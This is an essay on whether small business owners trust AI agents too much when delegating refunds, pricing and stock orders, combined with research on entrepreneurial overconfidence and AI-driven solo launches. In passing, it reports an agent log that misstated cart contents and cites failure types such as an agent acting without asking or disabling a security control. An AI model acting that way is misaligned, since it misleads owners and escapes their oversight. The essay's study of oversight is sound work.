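# Overconfidence among small operators who delegate consequential decisions to AI agents

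## What does it mean to trust an AI agent too much?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or editing files. Businesses of every size can now buy one, including one-person businesses.

Suppose a woman who sells outdoor clothing online connects an AI agent to her shop software, suppliers and payment processor. She tells it to issue refunds, reorder stock when it runs low and keep prices competitive. The agent works through the night, and she reads its summary at breakfast if she has time. She is a small operator, meaning a person who runs a business alone or with a handful of staff, and so both directs the agent and is its only overseer. If she thinks the agent fails less often than it does, nobody else in the business will correct her. The psychology of overconfidence, the economics of entrepreneurship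 and the older study of how people work alongside automatic machinery can help show whether small operators tend to make this mistake.

### Delegation and consequential decisions

Delegation means giving an agent authority to carry out a task, including choices about how to do it. These choices are easy to overlook. An instruction to keep prices competitive, for example, leaves the agent to decide which competitors count, how often to adjust prices and how low to go. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft Research, treats this discretion as unavoidable because people give instructions in loose everyday language. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes delegation from consultation, in which a person asks an AI for ideas but keeps the decision. An owner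 who asks for suggested prices and enters them herself is consulting, but she is delegating if she lets the agent edit the price list.

A consequential decision is one whose failure is costly or hard to reverse for the business or its customers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) among the task properties relevant to delegation. The shop's jobs differ on these properties. The shop can rarely recover a refund paid to a fraudster. It may be able to return surplus winter coats to the supplier, less a fee. A wrong price is quick to correct, but the owner then has to honour orders already placed, or cancel them and accept the bad reviews.

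People seem to consider reversibility when deciding how far to trust an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide freedom on advice and low-stakes jobs but wanted to confirm actions that were both irreversible and visible to outsiders. An email task with only moderate stakes produced the lowest trust (3.10 out of 5) and the strongest desire to approve the agent's action (4.65). A high-stakes task whose result they could verify did not have that effect. This instinct is sensible, but it may mislead a shopkeeper who delegates pricing, because a price change seems reversible only until a customer buys at the new price.

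### When delegation pays

The failure rate, q, is the share of delegated tasks that go wrong without anyone catching them in time. An error that the owner spots and fixes does not count towards it. Suppose that each success saves her an amount G and each uncaught failure costs her L. Over many tasks, the average result per task is

(1 − q)G − qL = G − q(G + L)

which is positive only while q is below G/(G + L).

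Suppose a task done well saves $20, or half an hour of the owner's time at $40 an hour, and a failure costs $5,000. A small shop could lose about that much overnight. If the agent lists a $250 coat at $25, twenty-two orders give away $4,950. Delegating then breaks even at a failure rate q of 20/5,020, about 0.4%, or one failure in 251 tasks. An owner who believes that q is 0.1% expects to gain about $15 a task. If q is really 1%, she loses about $30 a task. At ten tasks a day, she would lose about $9,000 in a month when she expected to gain about $4,500.

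Trusting an agent too much can therefore be defined fairly exactly as delegating because one believes q is below the threshold when it is above it. An owner who puts q at 0.01% when it is 0.1% is off by a factor of ten, but she is still right to delegate because both figures are below her threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes. If a failure cost only $100, she could accept a failure rate of one in six. Refunds, stock orders and prices each need their own G and L, so a single judgment of the agent's reliability will not cover all of them.

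### Calibration and the three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how likely people think an outcome is and how often it happens. In an example from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments gets about 70% of them right. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do.

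Lee and See also discuss resolution, or how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Poor resolution is probably the shop owner's biggest problem. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time both seem to work, but in her shop the difference between them is $45 a task.

Psychologists long used the word overconfidence for several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pulled them apart:

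- Overestimation is thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. Moore and Healy give the case of a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. The owner overestimates if she thinks that she and her agent botch one refund in a thousand when they botch one in a hundred.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. The owner reads about a shop whose agent paid the same refund forty times, and decides that its owner must have written careless instructions. Hers are no better.
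- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. She has watched a hundred refunds go through without a mistake and considers the matter settled. Yet an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks has a 37% chance of a clean first hundred.

Overprecision seems to be the most persistent form of overconfidence. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time.

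Overestimation and overplacement can both reverse. Six-foot putts are hard, and Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that professional golfers believe they sink about 75% of them when the true figure is nearer 55%. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate how well they did while still ranking themselves above everyone else. Moore and Healy's explanation relies on imperfect information, not vanity. People are unsure how well they performed, so their estimates fall somewhere between what they expected beforehand and what they seemed to observe. They know even less about other people, so their estimates of others stay closer to what they expected.

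If the same reasoning holds for judgments about agents, owners are not necessarily overconfident, and whether they are depends largely on what they expected at the start. An owner who expected one failure in twenty but sees one in a hundred will probably settle on an estimate somewhere in between, and so trust the agent too little. Another owner, who believed a vendor's promise of near-perfect accuracy, will see the same record and trust the agent too much.

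### Confidence in oneself, in the agent and in one's own checking

An owner who says "it will be fine" could mean that she runs her business well, that the agent does its work well, or that she would notice if it didn't. She can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

Entrepreneurs who overrate themselves do not necessarily overrate their AI agents or delegate too much to them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju gave 240 people grammar checks, travel plans and questions about images, along with a simulated AI whose accuracy on each kind of task the researchers had fixed in advance. Each time, the participant either accepted the AI's output or acted alone. That choice depended mainly on how accurate participants believed the AI was. Self-confidence mattered less, and where it mattered, it made people rely on the AI less. An owner with a high opinion of her own judgment might therefore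 keep pricing decisions to herself, though accepting or rejecting scripted answers is very different from running a shop.

Confidence in an agent should differ from job to job, but in practice it carries over from one to another. Biswas and colleagues found that when participants finished one kind of task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher, they began the next kind rating it 3 to 4 points higher, although its performance on one did not predict its performance on the other. An owner impressed by the agent's polite refund emails may well start out trusting its pricing decisions too much.

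The delegation rule depends on how well the owner thinks she checks the agent's work. If the agent makes an error on a share e of tasks, and she catches a share c of those errors, then the share of tasks with an uncaught error is q = e(1 − c). Suppose she believes, correctly, that e is 1%, and thinks that she catches nine errors in ten. She estimates q at 0.1% and delegates. If she actually catches four in ten, q is 0.6%, and she loses about $10 a task even though she is right about the agent's error rate.

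The figure of four in ten comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. A shop owner knows her trade better than a beginner knows programming, so she may be better than these participants at catching an agent's mistakes on refunds, but worse on work she delegated because she doesn't understand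 it.

Shopping tasks can go wrong in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to have an agent put a pizza in an online cart. One employee also asked for two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items as in the cart when only two were there.

Worse, the most severe failures may be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users rate examples from 23 categories of agent failure, and the categories they judged most severe were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). A user can see flattery on the screen, but may see no sign that an agent has taken a costly step without asking or switched off a security control to finish a job. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios,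 not measured detection rates. But if they are roughly right, c is lowest where L is highest, and an owner who judges her checking by the small mistakes she catches will overestimate how well it works.

### What sets a small operator apart

A large retailer could misjudge the same agent by the same amount, but it would usually have a bookkeeper to query odd refunds and a buyer to question a delivery of four hundred coats. A small operator has no one else to catch the agent's mistakes. The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy counts 29.8 million American businesses with no employees (*Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business*, 2026). They make up 82.3% of small businesses, which the office defines as firms with up to 499 employees. Of those without employees, 86.7% are sole proprietorships, in which the law does not separate the owner's money from the firm's.

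Her reserves are thin as well. JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) covers 2.1 million firms that bank with Chase. In 2025, the typical firm had enough cash to cover 17.6 days of expenses without any income, and median revenue was $125,200 a year. If expenses roughly match revenue, that is about $6,000 in cash. One $5,000 failure would use up most of it, and four would cost $20,000, or 16% of the year's revenue.

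This makes the delegation rule too lenient for her. The rule uses averages, but she could run out of money in the first few hundred tasks, before her results settle near the average. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the agent is worth using, with an average gain of about $5 a task. But she has roughly a one in eight chance of two or more failures in the first 200 tasks, which would cost at least $10,000 when her account held $6,000. The savings on the other tasks won't replace that money, because they are mostly hours of her time. A retailer that runs the same agent on a hundred thousand tasks can absorb the losses from bad weeks. The owner is likely to use her own savings. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026), 64% of firms without employees that met financial difficulties used the owner's personal funds, compared with 54% of firms with employees.

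She also has little time to check, and every minute of checking comes out of the $20. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Five extra minutes cost the shop owner about $3.30. If the agent errs on 1% of tasks, the check is worth its cost even if it catches only one error in ten. If the agent errs on 0.1%, the check has to catch two errors in three to be worth its cost. An owner who underestimates the agent's error rate will therefore rationally check less and let more errors through. Checking also fades for psychological reasons.

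### The cost of trusting too little

Lee and See treat too little trust as a failure, as well as too much. In their example of too much trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground after 24 hours off course. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the potential gains. In the shop, an owner who believes that q is 1% when it is really 0.1% keeps the work for herself. Over 300 tasks, she gives up about $4,500, or $15 a task, and spends 150 hours doing what the agent would have done.

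The loss from never delegating to an agent does not appear on a bank statement. An owner who trusts an agent too much will sooner or later have a $5,000 failure to learn from, if she notices it. An owner who never delegates can stay wrong about the agent for years, because she has no record of what it would have got right.

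## Do overconfident people start too many businesses?

Psychologists and economists were studying overconfidence in business owners decades before owners could delegate decisions to AI agents. Most of this research concerns the decision to open a business, and is meant to explain excess entry, in which more businesses enter a market than it can profitably support. Owners who misjudge their own prospects, even with their savings at stake, might well misjudge an agent too. But the evidence that owners misjudge their prospects is more mixed than people often assume.

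### What new owners expect

The best-known figures come from *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), who surveyed members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an American association of small firms, in spring 1985. They analysed answers from 2,994 people who had recently become owners. About 64% had started their businesses and 30% had bought them. Nearly half were in retail, and the median owner had been in business for a year.

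The researchers asked owners for the odds, from 0 to 10 in 10, that their business would succeed, and then for the odds of "any business like yours". For their own business, 81% of owners gave odds of 7 in 10 or better, and a third gave 10 in 10. Only 39% gave businesses like theirs odds of 7 in 10 or better. The average was 8.1 in 10 for their own business and 5.9 in 10 for similar ones. 68% of owners rated their own odds above those of similar businesses, 27% rated them the same and 5% rated them lower.

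Cooper and colleagues drew on older studies in which 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years, and reasoned that a realistic owner would put the chance of success at 5 in 10 at most. By that standard, the owners' average forecast of 81% was too high by 30 points or more. But an owner who sells up or retires has not necessarily failed. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, cite later American research in which about half of firms closed within four years, and owners considered only two-thirds of those unsuccessful. That makes the failure rate about one in three and the success rate about 67%, which would put the average forecast about 14 points too high. The question also left owners to decide what success meant and by when.

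The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 does not depend on the true failure rate. If these owners' businesses were typical of their kind, the two averages should have matched, so the gap looks like overplacement. Some of it may be justified, though, because most of these owners had already been in business for several months, while "any business like yours" could include those that closed in the first few weeks.

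More worryingly, owners' optimism was almost unrelated to their preparation. Cooper and colleagues checked nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience in the same trade, previous ownership and starting capital. Together these accounted for about 1% of the variation in owners' forecasts. Cooper and colleagues admit that the research behind the nine factors was patchy, but one would still expect someone with savings and ten years in the trade to be noticeably more hopeful than someone with neither. This is the problem of poor resolution again, since an owner's confidence was a very poor guide to her prospects.

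The survey cannot show that optimism made these people start businesses. They answered after committing themselves, and people tend to speak more favorably of a choice once they have made it. The survey also left out people who had considered opening a business and decided against it.

### A market in the laboratory

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, avoided both problems with a game in which people decided whether to enter a market before knowing how well they would do.

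1. A group of 12 to 16 players each hold $10. The experimenter announces the market's capacity, c, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. All the players decide at the same moment whether to enter. Anyone who stays out keeps the $10. Each player also forecasts how many people will enter.
3. A ranking of the entrants settles the payoffs. The top c entrants share $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every entrant below them loses $10.
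4. In twelve rounds chance sets the ranking. In another twelve, the players' scores on a test of skill set it. The test consists of puzzles in some sessions and of a quiz on sports and current events in others.

When players decide whether to enter, they know whether skill or chance will determine their rank. They take the test and learn their ranks only after all 24 decisions, so they cannot adjust to bad results. The chance rounds serve as a control for people who enter because they enjoy a gamble. Those people should enter about as often under either ranking, so any extra entry in the skill rounds comes from people betting on their own skill.

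Take a round with a capacity of four and fourteen players. The four paid places are worth $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people enter, four of them gain $50 between them and the other five lose $50, so the market as a whole makes nothing. With E entrants, where E is at least c, the total is

industry profit = 50 − 10(E − c)

When chance sets the ranking, at most nine people can enter without an expected loss, because a tenth entrant would give everyone an expected loss of $1. If skill sets the ranking and eleven people enter, seven of them lose $10 each, and the group has a net loss of $20, or $1.82 per entrant. Someone who is sure of finishing third still has good reason to enter, since third place pays $10, but the eleven entrants cannot all finish in the top three.

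Industry profit averaged $16.87 a round when players were ranked by chance and −$1.56 when they were ranked by skill. Each surplus entrant lowers industry profit by $10, so nearly two more people entered per round when the ranking depended on skill. Most players did not consistently overestimate or underestimate how many people would enter, and they tended to expect a profit for themselves and a loss for the other entrants.

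Camerer and Lovallo also varied how they recruited people. For half of the sessions, the invitation told volunteers that their pay would depend on their performance on sports and current-events trivia, and that very good players could earn a considerable sum. The people who turned up presumably thought they were good at trivia, but they apparently overlooked that everyone else in the room had answered the same invitation for the same reason, so the competition would be stiff. In those sessions, the skill rounds lost an average of $13.13, while the chance rounds made $13.96.

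Camerer and Lovallo called this reference-group neglect. People compare themselves with people in general and forget that their rivals also chose to compete because they thought they were good. The woman who sells outdoor clothing may know more about waterproof jackets than anyone she meets in an ordinary week, but her competitors also knew enough about jackets to open a shop.

### The same game with women and men

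Six of the eight original sessions contained only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with equal numbers of women and men. Their first experiment, with 118 people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, stayed close to the original but used mazes as the puzzles. Their second, with 112 people at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, ranked players by how many sums they could do, a task on which women and men tend to score equally well. The table gives average industry profit per round on a common scale where the stake is 10.

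| Experiment | How players were recruited | Ranking by chance | Ranking by skill | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | General invitation | 19.79 | 10.83 | 8.96 |
| Camerer and Lovallo | Invitation mentioned skill | 13.96 | −13.13 | 27.09 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | General invitation | 25.21 | 23.75 | 1.46 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | Invitation mentioned skill | 33.33 | 28.54 | 4.79 |
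| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | General invitation | 26.04 | 21.04 | 5.00 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | Invitation mentioned skill | 21.04 | 20.42 | 0.62 |

Profit was lower under skill ranking in every row, but it fell much less in the replications than in the original study. Danková and Servátka could not distinguish the overall fall from chance in either replication. They found a weak effect in New Zealand (p = 0.084) when they left out two sessions whose rounds did not match up. Mentioning skill in the invitation did not make the fall reliably larger in either country.

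In New Zealand, the trivia invitation made women more cautious. Women entered in 27% of their decisions after the trivia invitation and 43% after the general one, while men entered in 48% and 45%, respectively. The women who responded to the trivia invitation also scored lower on the quiz than the men who did, so their caution made sense.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the link between overconfidence and excess entry does not hold in a mixed population. That seems to describe the results correctly, but the presence of women cannot fully explain them. The men in the replications did not respond to skill ranking noticeably more than the women did. The New Zealand players also entered less than the original players when ranking was random, a difference unrelated to overconfidence. The studies also differed in country, decade and recruitment.

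The size of the effect is more informative than whether it was statistically significant. In both replications, the fall in profit corresponds to about 0.3 extra entrants a round, compared with 1.8 in the original. Either replication would have clearly shown an effect as large as the original's, but a smaller effect could well be real and go undetected in experiments of this size.

### Crowded easy markets and empty hard ones

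In experiments, overconfident people crowd into easy trades but not hard ones, so overconfidence does not simply make people rush into business. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, and participants in an entry game. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence, or lack of it, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. Collins recounts that when the researchers varied the game's difficulty, too many people entered if the industry looked easy and too few if it looked hard.

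Someone who considers only whether she could run a business will be willing to start a café but not a magnesium mine. Most other people will judge the same way, so the café faces more competition than she expects and the mine faces less.

Even people who think about their rivals can make this mistake. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, derive it from the ordinary rules for updating beliefs on imperfect information. Suppose a woman expects to get 5 out of 10 on an unfamiliar quiz. It turns out to be easy, and everyone gets 9. She isn't certain how she did, so she guesses 8. She knows even less about the others' scores, so she guesses 7 for them. She has underestimated her own score but still believes she is ahead. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, and believe she is behind. In a contest that pays by rank, those beliefs would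 lead her to enter the easy market and avoid the hard one.

In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) tested whether this happens with money at stake. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, and let each choose which quiz to compete on for a prize. One quiz carried a $45 prize and the other a $90 prize, and a better rank earned more tickets in the draw for that quiz's prize. Of the 160, 107 chose the easy quiz. They could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for entrants on the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better by switching. The size of the prize hardly mattered, since 70% chose the easy quiz when it carried the $90 prize and 64% did when it carried the $45 one.

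These people's choices followed how they thought they compared with everyone else. Overestimating their own scores did not lead them to enter, since they had underestimated their scores on the easy quiz by about one question in ten.

A second experiment added the option of staying out in return for a small chance of $15. Only 15% took it, and 64% still chose the easy quiz. Cain and colleagues also made half of the participants estimate other people's scores and choices before deciding, so that they would not forget about the competition. This made no difference (65% chose the easy quiz, against 64% of the rest), so the participants were misjudging their rivals even after considering them.

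Better information should therefore help more than a reminder to think. Moore and Small (2007) found that people's beliefs about being better or worse than others become less extreme when they receive accurate information about how the others performed. But information may not fully solve the problem. In *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, Moore and Cain (2007) gave the players of an entry game full results over twelve rounds, and too many still entered the easy contests. Most founders have fewer chances to learn from their results, since few open twelve businesses.

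Even if hard tasks make people think they are worse than others, people who run difficult businesses sound sure of themselves because confident people are the ones who choose to run them. In the second experiment, those who competed on the hard quiz thought they had scored 5.3 and that the average was 5.1, but they had scored 2.3. Those who stayed out altogether put themselves more than a point below average. A survey of people in a difficult trade will therefore include confident people even when the difficulty has put most others off.

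Cain and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They had 277 people rate how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, 118 in all, and compared the ratings with records of new firms. Industries that seemed easier had more entry, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. Restaurants and bars, near the easy end, had 446 new firms a year per 10,000 existing ones, while banks and other deposit-takers had 113. There were exceptions, such as petroleum and coal products, which ranked among the hardest industries but had 520. People may also call a trade easy because they see so many others going into it. Still, food shops, gift shops and small retailers, which many small operators run, cluster at the easy end.

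### Confident countries

Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007), in *I think I can, I think I can*, compared countries instead of individuals. New businesses were less likely to survive in countries where people reported more confidence in their ability to run a business. Koellinger and colleagues suggest that some countries have many start-ups because their people are more confident, and perhaps overconfident.

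Hogarth and Karelaia object that this measures confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody compared people's beliefs about their skills with their actual skills. Also, anything that draws more people in a country into business, such as cheap registration or a shortage of jobs, will probably draw in some weaker candidates and lower the survival rate. Founders there may report more confidence simply because they have started a business. The correlation is consistent with overconfidence causing excess entry, but also with several other explanations.

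### Failure without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia show that many businesses will fail even if no one is overconfident.

In their model, each would-be founder has a true level of skill, Y, and an estimate of it, X. The estimates are right on average, but they match true skill only imperfectly, with a correlation below 1. A business succeeds if its founder's skill exceeds a threshold, y_c, which is higher in tougher markets. Entering costs K, and a successful founder gains the amount by which her skill exceeds the threshold. A person whose estimate is x therefore enters if

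E[max(Y − y_c, 0) | X = x] > K

which means that her expected gain, given what she believes about herself, covers the cost. Some people with high estimates have skill below the threshold. They enter and fail. Others have the skill but a low estimate of it, so they stay out.

Many new businesses can fail even when people are not overconfident on average. Suppose that 30 people in a town of 100 could run a successful shop. Of those 30, 21 realise it and open one, while the other 9 stay in their jobs. Another 9 people wrongly think they could run a shop, and open one too. The number of people who believe they can succeed equals the number who can, so the town as a whole is not overconfident, yet 30% of its new shops fail. If the town were underconfident, and only 15 capable people and 5 incapable ones opened shops, a quarter of the shops would still fail. The 15 capable people who stayed out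 would not appear in the statistics.

Hogarth and Karelaia simulated populations of 100 would-be founders, 50,000 times for each set of assumptions. In one market, only the top 16% had the skill to succeed. Even when people there underrated themselves by nearly one standard deviation on average, 22.4% of those who entered failed. When people's self-assessments were unbiased on average, every founder who failed in that market had overestimated their skill, so a study of only the failures would have found overconfidence in all of them.

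Telling people to be less confident would then be poor advice. In the simulations, lower confidence led to fewer failures but more missed opportunities, while more accurate self-knowledge reduced both.

The same reasoning applies to delegation. Suppose a thousand owners judge the same agent, whose true failure rate is slightly too high for delegation to be worthwhile. Their guesses are right on average, but about half are too low, and those owners delegate. Every owner who delegates has therefore underestimated the failure rate, although owners as a group have not. This selection effect does not depend on vanity, and it would be larger for agents that are harder to judge.

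One problem with using Hogarth and Karelaia's model to explain away the evidence on entry is that it defines excess entry differently from Camerer and Lovallo's game. Hogarth and Karelaia count any failed entrant as excess entry, while in the game the term means that so many people enter that they lose money as a group. People in the model allow properly for the unreliability of their estimates, so they make money on average by entering, even though some fail.

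Hogarth and Karelaia argue that extra entry in the skill rounds does not prove overconfidence, because a player who knows something about her rank has more reason to act than one who knows nothing. That defence fits the sessions with a general invitation, in which the skill rounds made an average profit of $10.83, but it fits the trivia volunteers less well, since they lost $13.13 a round. Noisy judgment can produce losses like that, but only if people take their rough estimates at face value, which would itself be a kind of overconfidence called overprecision.

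By the same test, Danková and Servátka's players were not entering too often. Their markets made money on average under both kinds of ranking.

### A taste for betting on oneself

People might also enter because they like taking risks in a field they know. Most people avoid ambiguous gambles, where the odds are unknown, but they seem to mind them less when the outcome depends on their own knowledge or skill.

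In *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence* (Grieco and Hogarth, 2004), students took a general-knowledge and logic test and then made six choices between a 50–50 gamble worth €1 on average and a gamble with unknown odds. For the main group, the chance of winning the unknown gamble was the student's percentile on the test, so someone who had beaten 70% of the others had a 70% chance. A control group was told only that the odds were unknown. The main group chose the unknown gamble 47% of the time, and the control group chose it 33% of the time.

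Half of the main group had taken a hard version of the test and overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions out of 20. The other half had taken an easy version and underestimated theirs by 1.8. If overconfidence caused the preference for the unknown gamble, the first half should have chosen it more often. They chose it 3.2 times out of six, against 2.6 for the other half, a small difference that could easily be chance.

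Grieco and Hogarth conclude that overconfidence plays no role, but they measured overestimation. Cain and colleagues also found that overestimation did not drive entry in their experiments, but that people's sense of how they compared with others did. A later step in Grieco and Hogarth's experiment supports this. They told the students their raw scores, which don't show rank, and let them choose again. Students who had taken the hard test and found that they had done worse than they thought now chose the unknown gamble only 1.7 times out of six, compared with 3.8 times for those who had taken the easy test. The disappointed students showed another form of reference-group neglect, treating a low score as a sign that others had beaten them even though the others had taken the same hard test.

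The students also estimated their own rank at the end. On average they put their chance of winning at 58%, which was exactly right, because weaker scorers had tended to drop out before the gambling began. But students who gave themselves better odds tended, if anything, to have worse ones (a correlation of −0.30). Beliefs that are correct on average but nearly useless for predicting how individuals will do are much closer to Hogarth and Karelaia's account than to widespread overconfidence.

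### Entry as a cheap experiment

A high failure rate can even be a sign of good judgment. Some businesses have a small chance of a very large payoff, and others are trials. The economist Gustavo Manso argues that a person starts a business partly to find out whether it will work, and can give it up if it won't.

Suppose a trial season costs the outdoor-clothing seller $10,000. The shop has a one in four chance of turning out to be worth $60,000, and otherwise she closes it and goes back to a job. On average she gains $5,000 by trying, even though three in four such shops will close. If she had to commit $40,000 before learning anything, the same odds would give her an average loss of $25,000. Her average gain therefore depends on being able to stop early, and on doing so if the trial goes badly.

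The owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey probably did not think of their businesses as trials. Half had invested at least $20,000, in 1980s money, and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more. A third said their business was certain to succeed, which people running an experiment do not usually say, though these owners may have been trying to encourage themselves. Manso's argument seems to fit someone who sells a few jackets online at weekends better than someone who has signed a five-year lease.

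### What would tell the explanations apart

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find people who were still deciding whether to start a business and ask them for the probability of reaching a stated profit by a stated date. They would then follow both those who went ahead and those who did not. If the whole group's forecasts were too high, people would be overestimating their chances. Noisy judgment would be enough to explain the results if the forecasts were right on average and only the entrants fell short of theirs. Failure rates cannot settle the question because many businesses would fail under any of these explanations, and surveys of people who already own a business cannot settle it either.

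This question is hard to answer because nobody observes how businesses would have done if the people who stayed out had started them. A programme that awarded start-up grants by lottery would help, because some winners would open businesses they would otherwise have abandoned. Their results would show how many good opportunities people usually miss.

Average returns would also be informative if they included everyone who tried and gave up, and counted lost wages as well as money invested. Trials, lottery tickets and well-judged but noisy entry should all pay on average, while overconfident entry might not. A person running a trial should also close the business when bad news arrives, and researchers have directly studied how entrepreneurs respond to bad news.

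An experimenter could use founders' own forecasts to test whether they like betting on themselves. If a founder says her shop has a 60% chance of succeeding, the experimenter could offer her a lottery with the same payoffs and a 65% chance of winning. She should take the lottery if she is merely overconfident, because she believes its odds are better, but she may turn it down if she values the chance to prove herself.

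Overplacement and noisy judgment are the hardest pair to separate because, on Moore and Healy's account, noisy judgment about rivals produces overplacement. One test would be to give would-be founders accurate figures on how existing businesses in their trade perform. If overplacement affects their decisions, entry should fall in trades that look easy and rise in trades that look hard. If people are merely unsure of their own ability, figures about other businesses should have much less effect on entry.

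## Has AI changed who starts a business, and how those businesses fare?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, has made some businesses much cheaper to start. In an interview, Praissman and Normyle's *The One-Person Business Boom* (2026), Michael Normyle, an economist at the stock-exchange company Nasdaq, argues that an idea that would never have covered an employee's wages may easily cover a $200-a-month AI subscription. If so, more people should be starting businesses, and more of them alone. Both have happened since 2022, but it is harder to say how much of the change AI caused, and harder still to say whether the new founders are judging their chances well.

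### More launches, mostly by people on their own

Some of the most detailed figures come from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new apps and other digital products for users to vote on. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches there in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, annual launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and kept growing into 2025.

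Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether AI had helped solo founders in particular, so they compared launches by one person with launches by teams of two or more. They estimated

log N(g,t) = α + β(Post × Solo) + γ(g) + δ(t) + ε(g,t)

where N(g,t) is the number of launches by group g (solo founders or teams) in month t. The term γ(g) allows for solo founders always having launched more products than teams, and δ(t) absorbs anything that affected both groups equally in a given month. That leaves β to measure how much more solo launches grew than team launches after ChatGPT came out. The estimate was 0.264, which means that the ratio of solo to team launches was about 30% higher after the release than before it. Compared with 2022, the ratio was 10% higher in 2023, 23% higher in 2024 and 86% higher in 2025.

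This design cannot measure how many launches AI caused. Teams had ChatGPT too, and their launches also grew. If AI had doubled launches in both groups, δ(t) would have absorbed the whole effect and β would have been zero.

It is also hard to be sure that β reflects AI. The ratio rose about as much from 2021 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, as from 2022 to 2023. Kim and colleagues trace the low 2021 figure to three unusual months, and leaving those out shrinks the gap by about a third. The jump in 2025 is far too big to dismiss this way. It fits the spread of AI tools that write whole programs, which is why Normyle also dates the boom from early 2025. But anything else that favoured solo founders by then, such as a weak job market, would show up in the same number.

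Counting launches can also mislead. If two friends who would once have launched an app together now launch one each, there is one fewer team launch and two more solo launches, although nobody new has gone into business. A person who launches six products is also counted six times.

### Products that founders drop

Kim and colleagues found that 95.1% of solo products launched on Product Hunt before ChatGPT's release had no update within 12 months. The share rose to 97% for products launched afterwards, an increase more than twice as large as the one for teams. AI can't explain much of this inactivity, because the share was already so high before ChatGPT. An "update" here means another post on Product Hunt, so a founder who improves her app every week but never posts about it again is counted as having dropped it.

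Teams do much better in the site's daily rankings. Before the release, they made about 21% of launches but half of the products in the top ten. Afterward, their share of the top ten rose to 53%, while their share of all launches fell by about two percentage points. Teams of more than five people gained the most.

Only ten products a day can reach the top ten, however many launch. Kim and colleagues' counts imply that roughly 8% of solo launches reached it before ChatGPT's release and 4% afterwards. Teams' chances fell too, from about 30% to 18%. A solo founder who judged her chances by how earlier launches had done would have overestimated them by a factor of two, even if her product was as good as theirs. But the rankings measure launch-day popularity among technology enthusiasts, and a product that misses the top ten can still earn its founder a living.

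### Who the new founders are

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compared American industries with above-median and below-median exposure to AI. They measured exposure by how often people used the AI model Claude for the kinds of task that each industry's workers do. After generative AI spread, the number of new firms grew about 20% more in the more exposed industries. Applications to register a business grew only 3.8% more in the more exposed sectors, but those data divide the economy into only 20 or so sectors, which may blur the difference.

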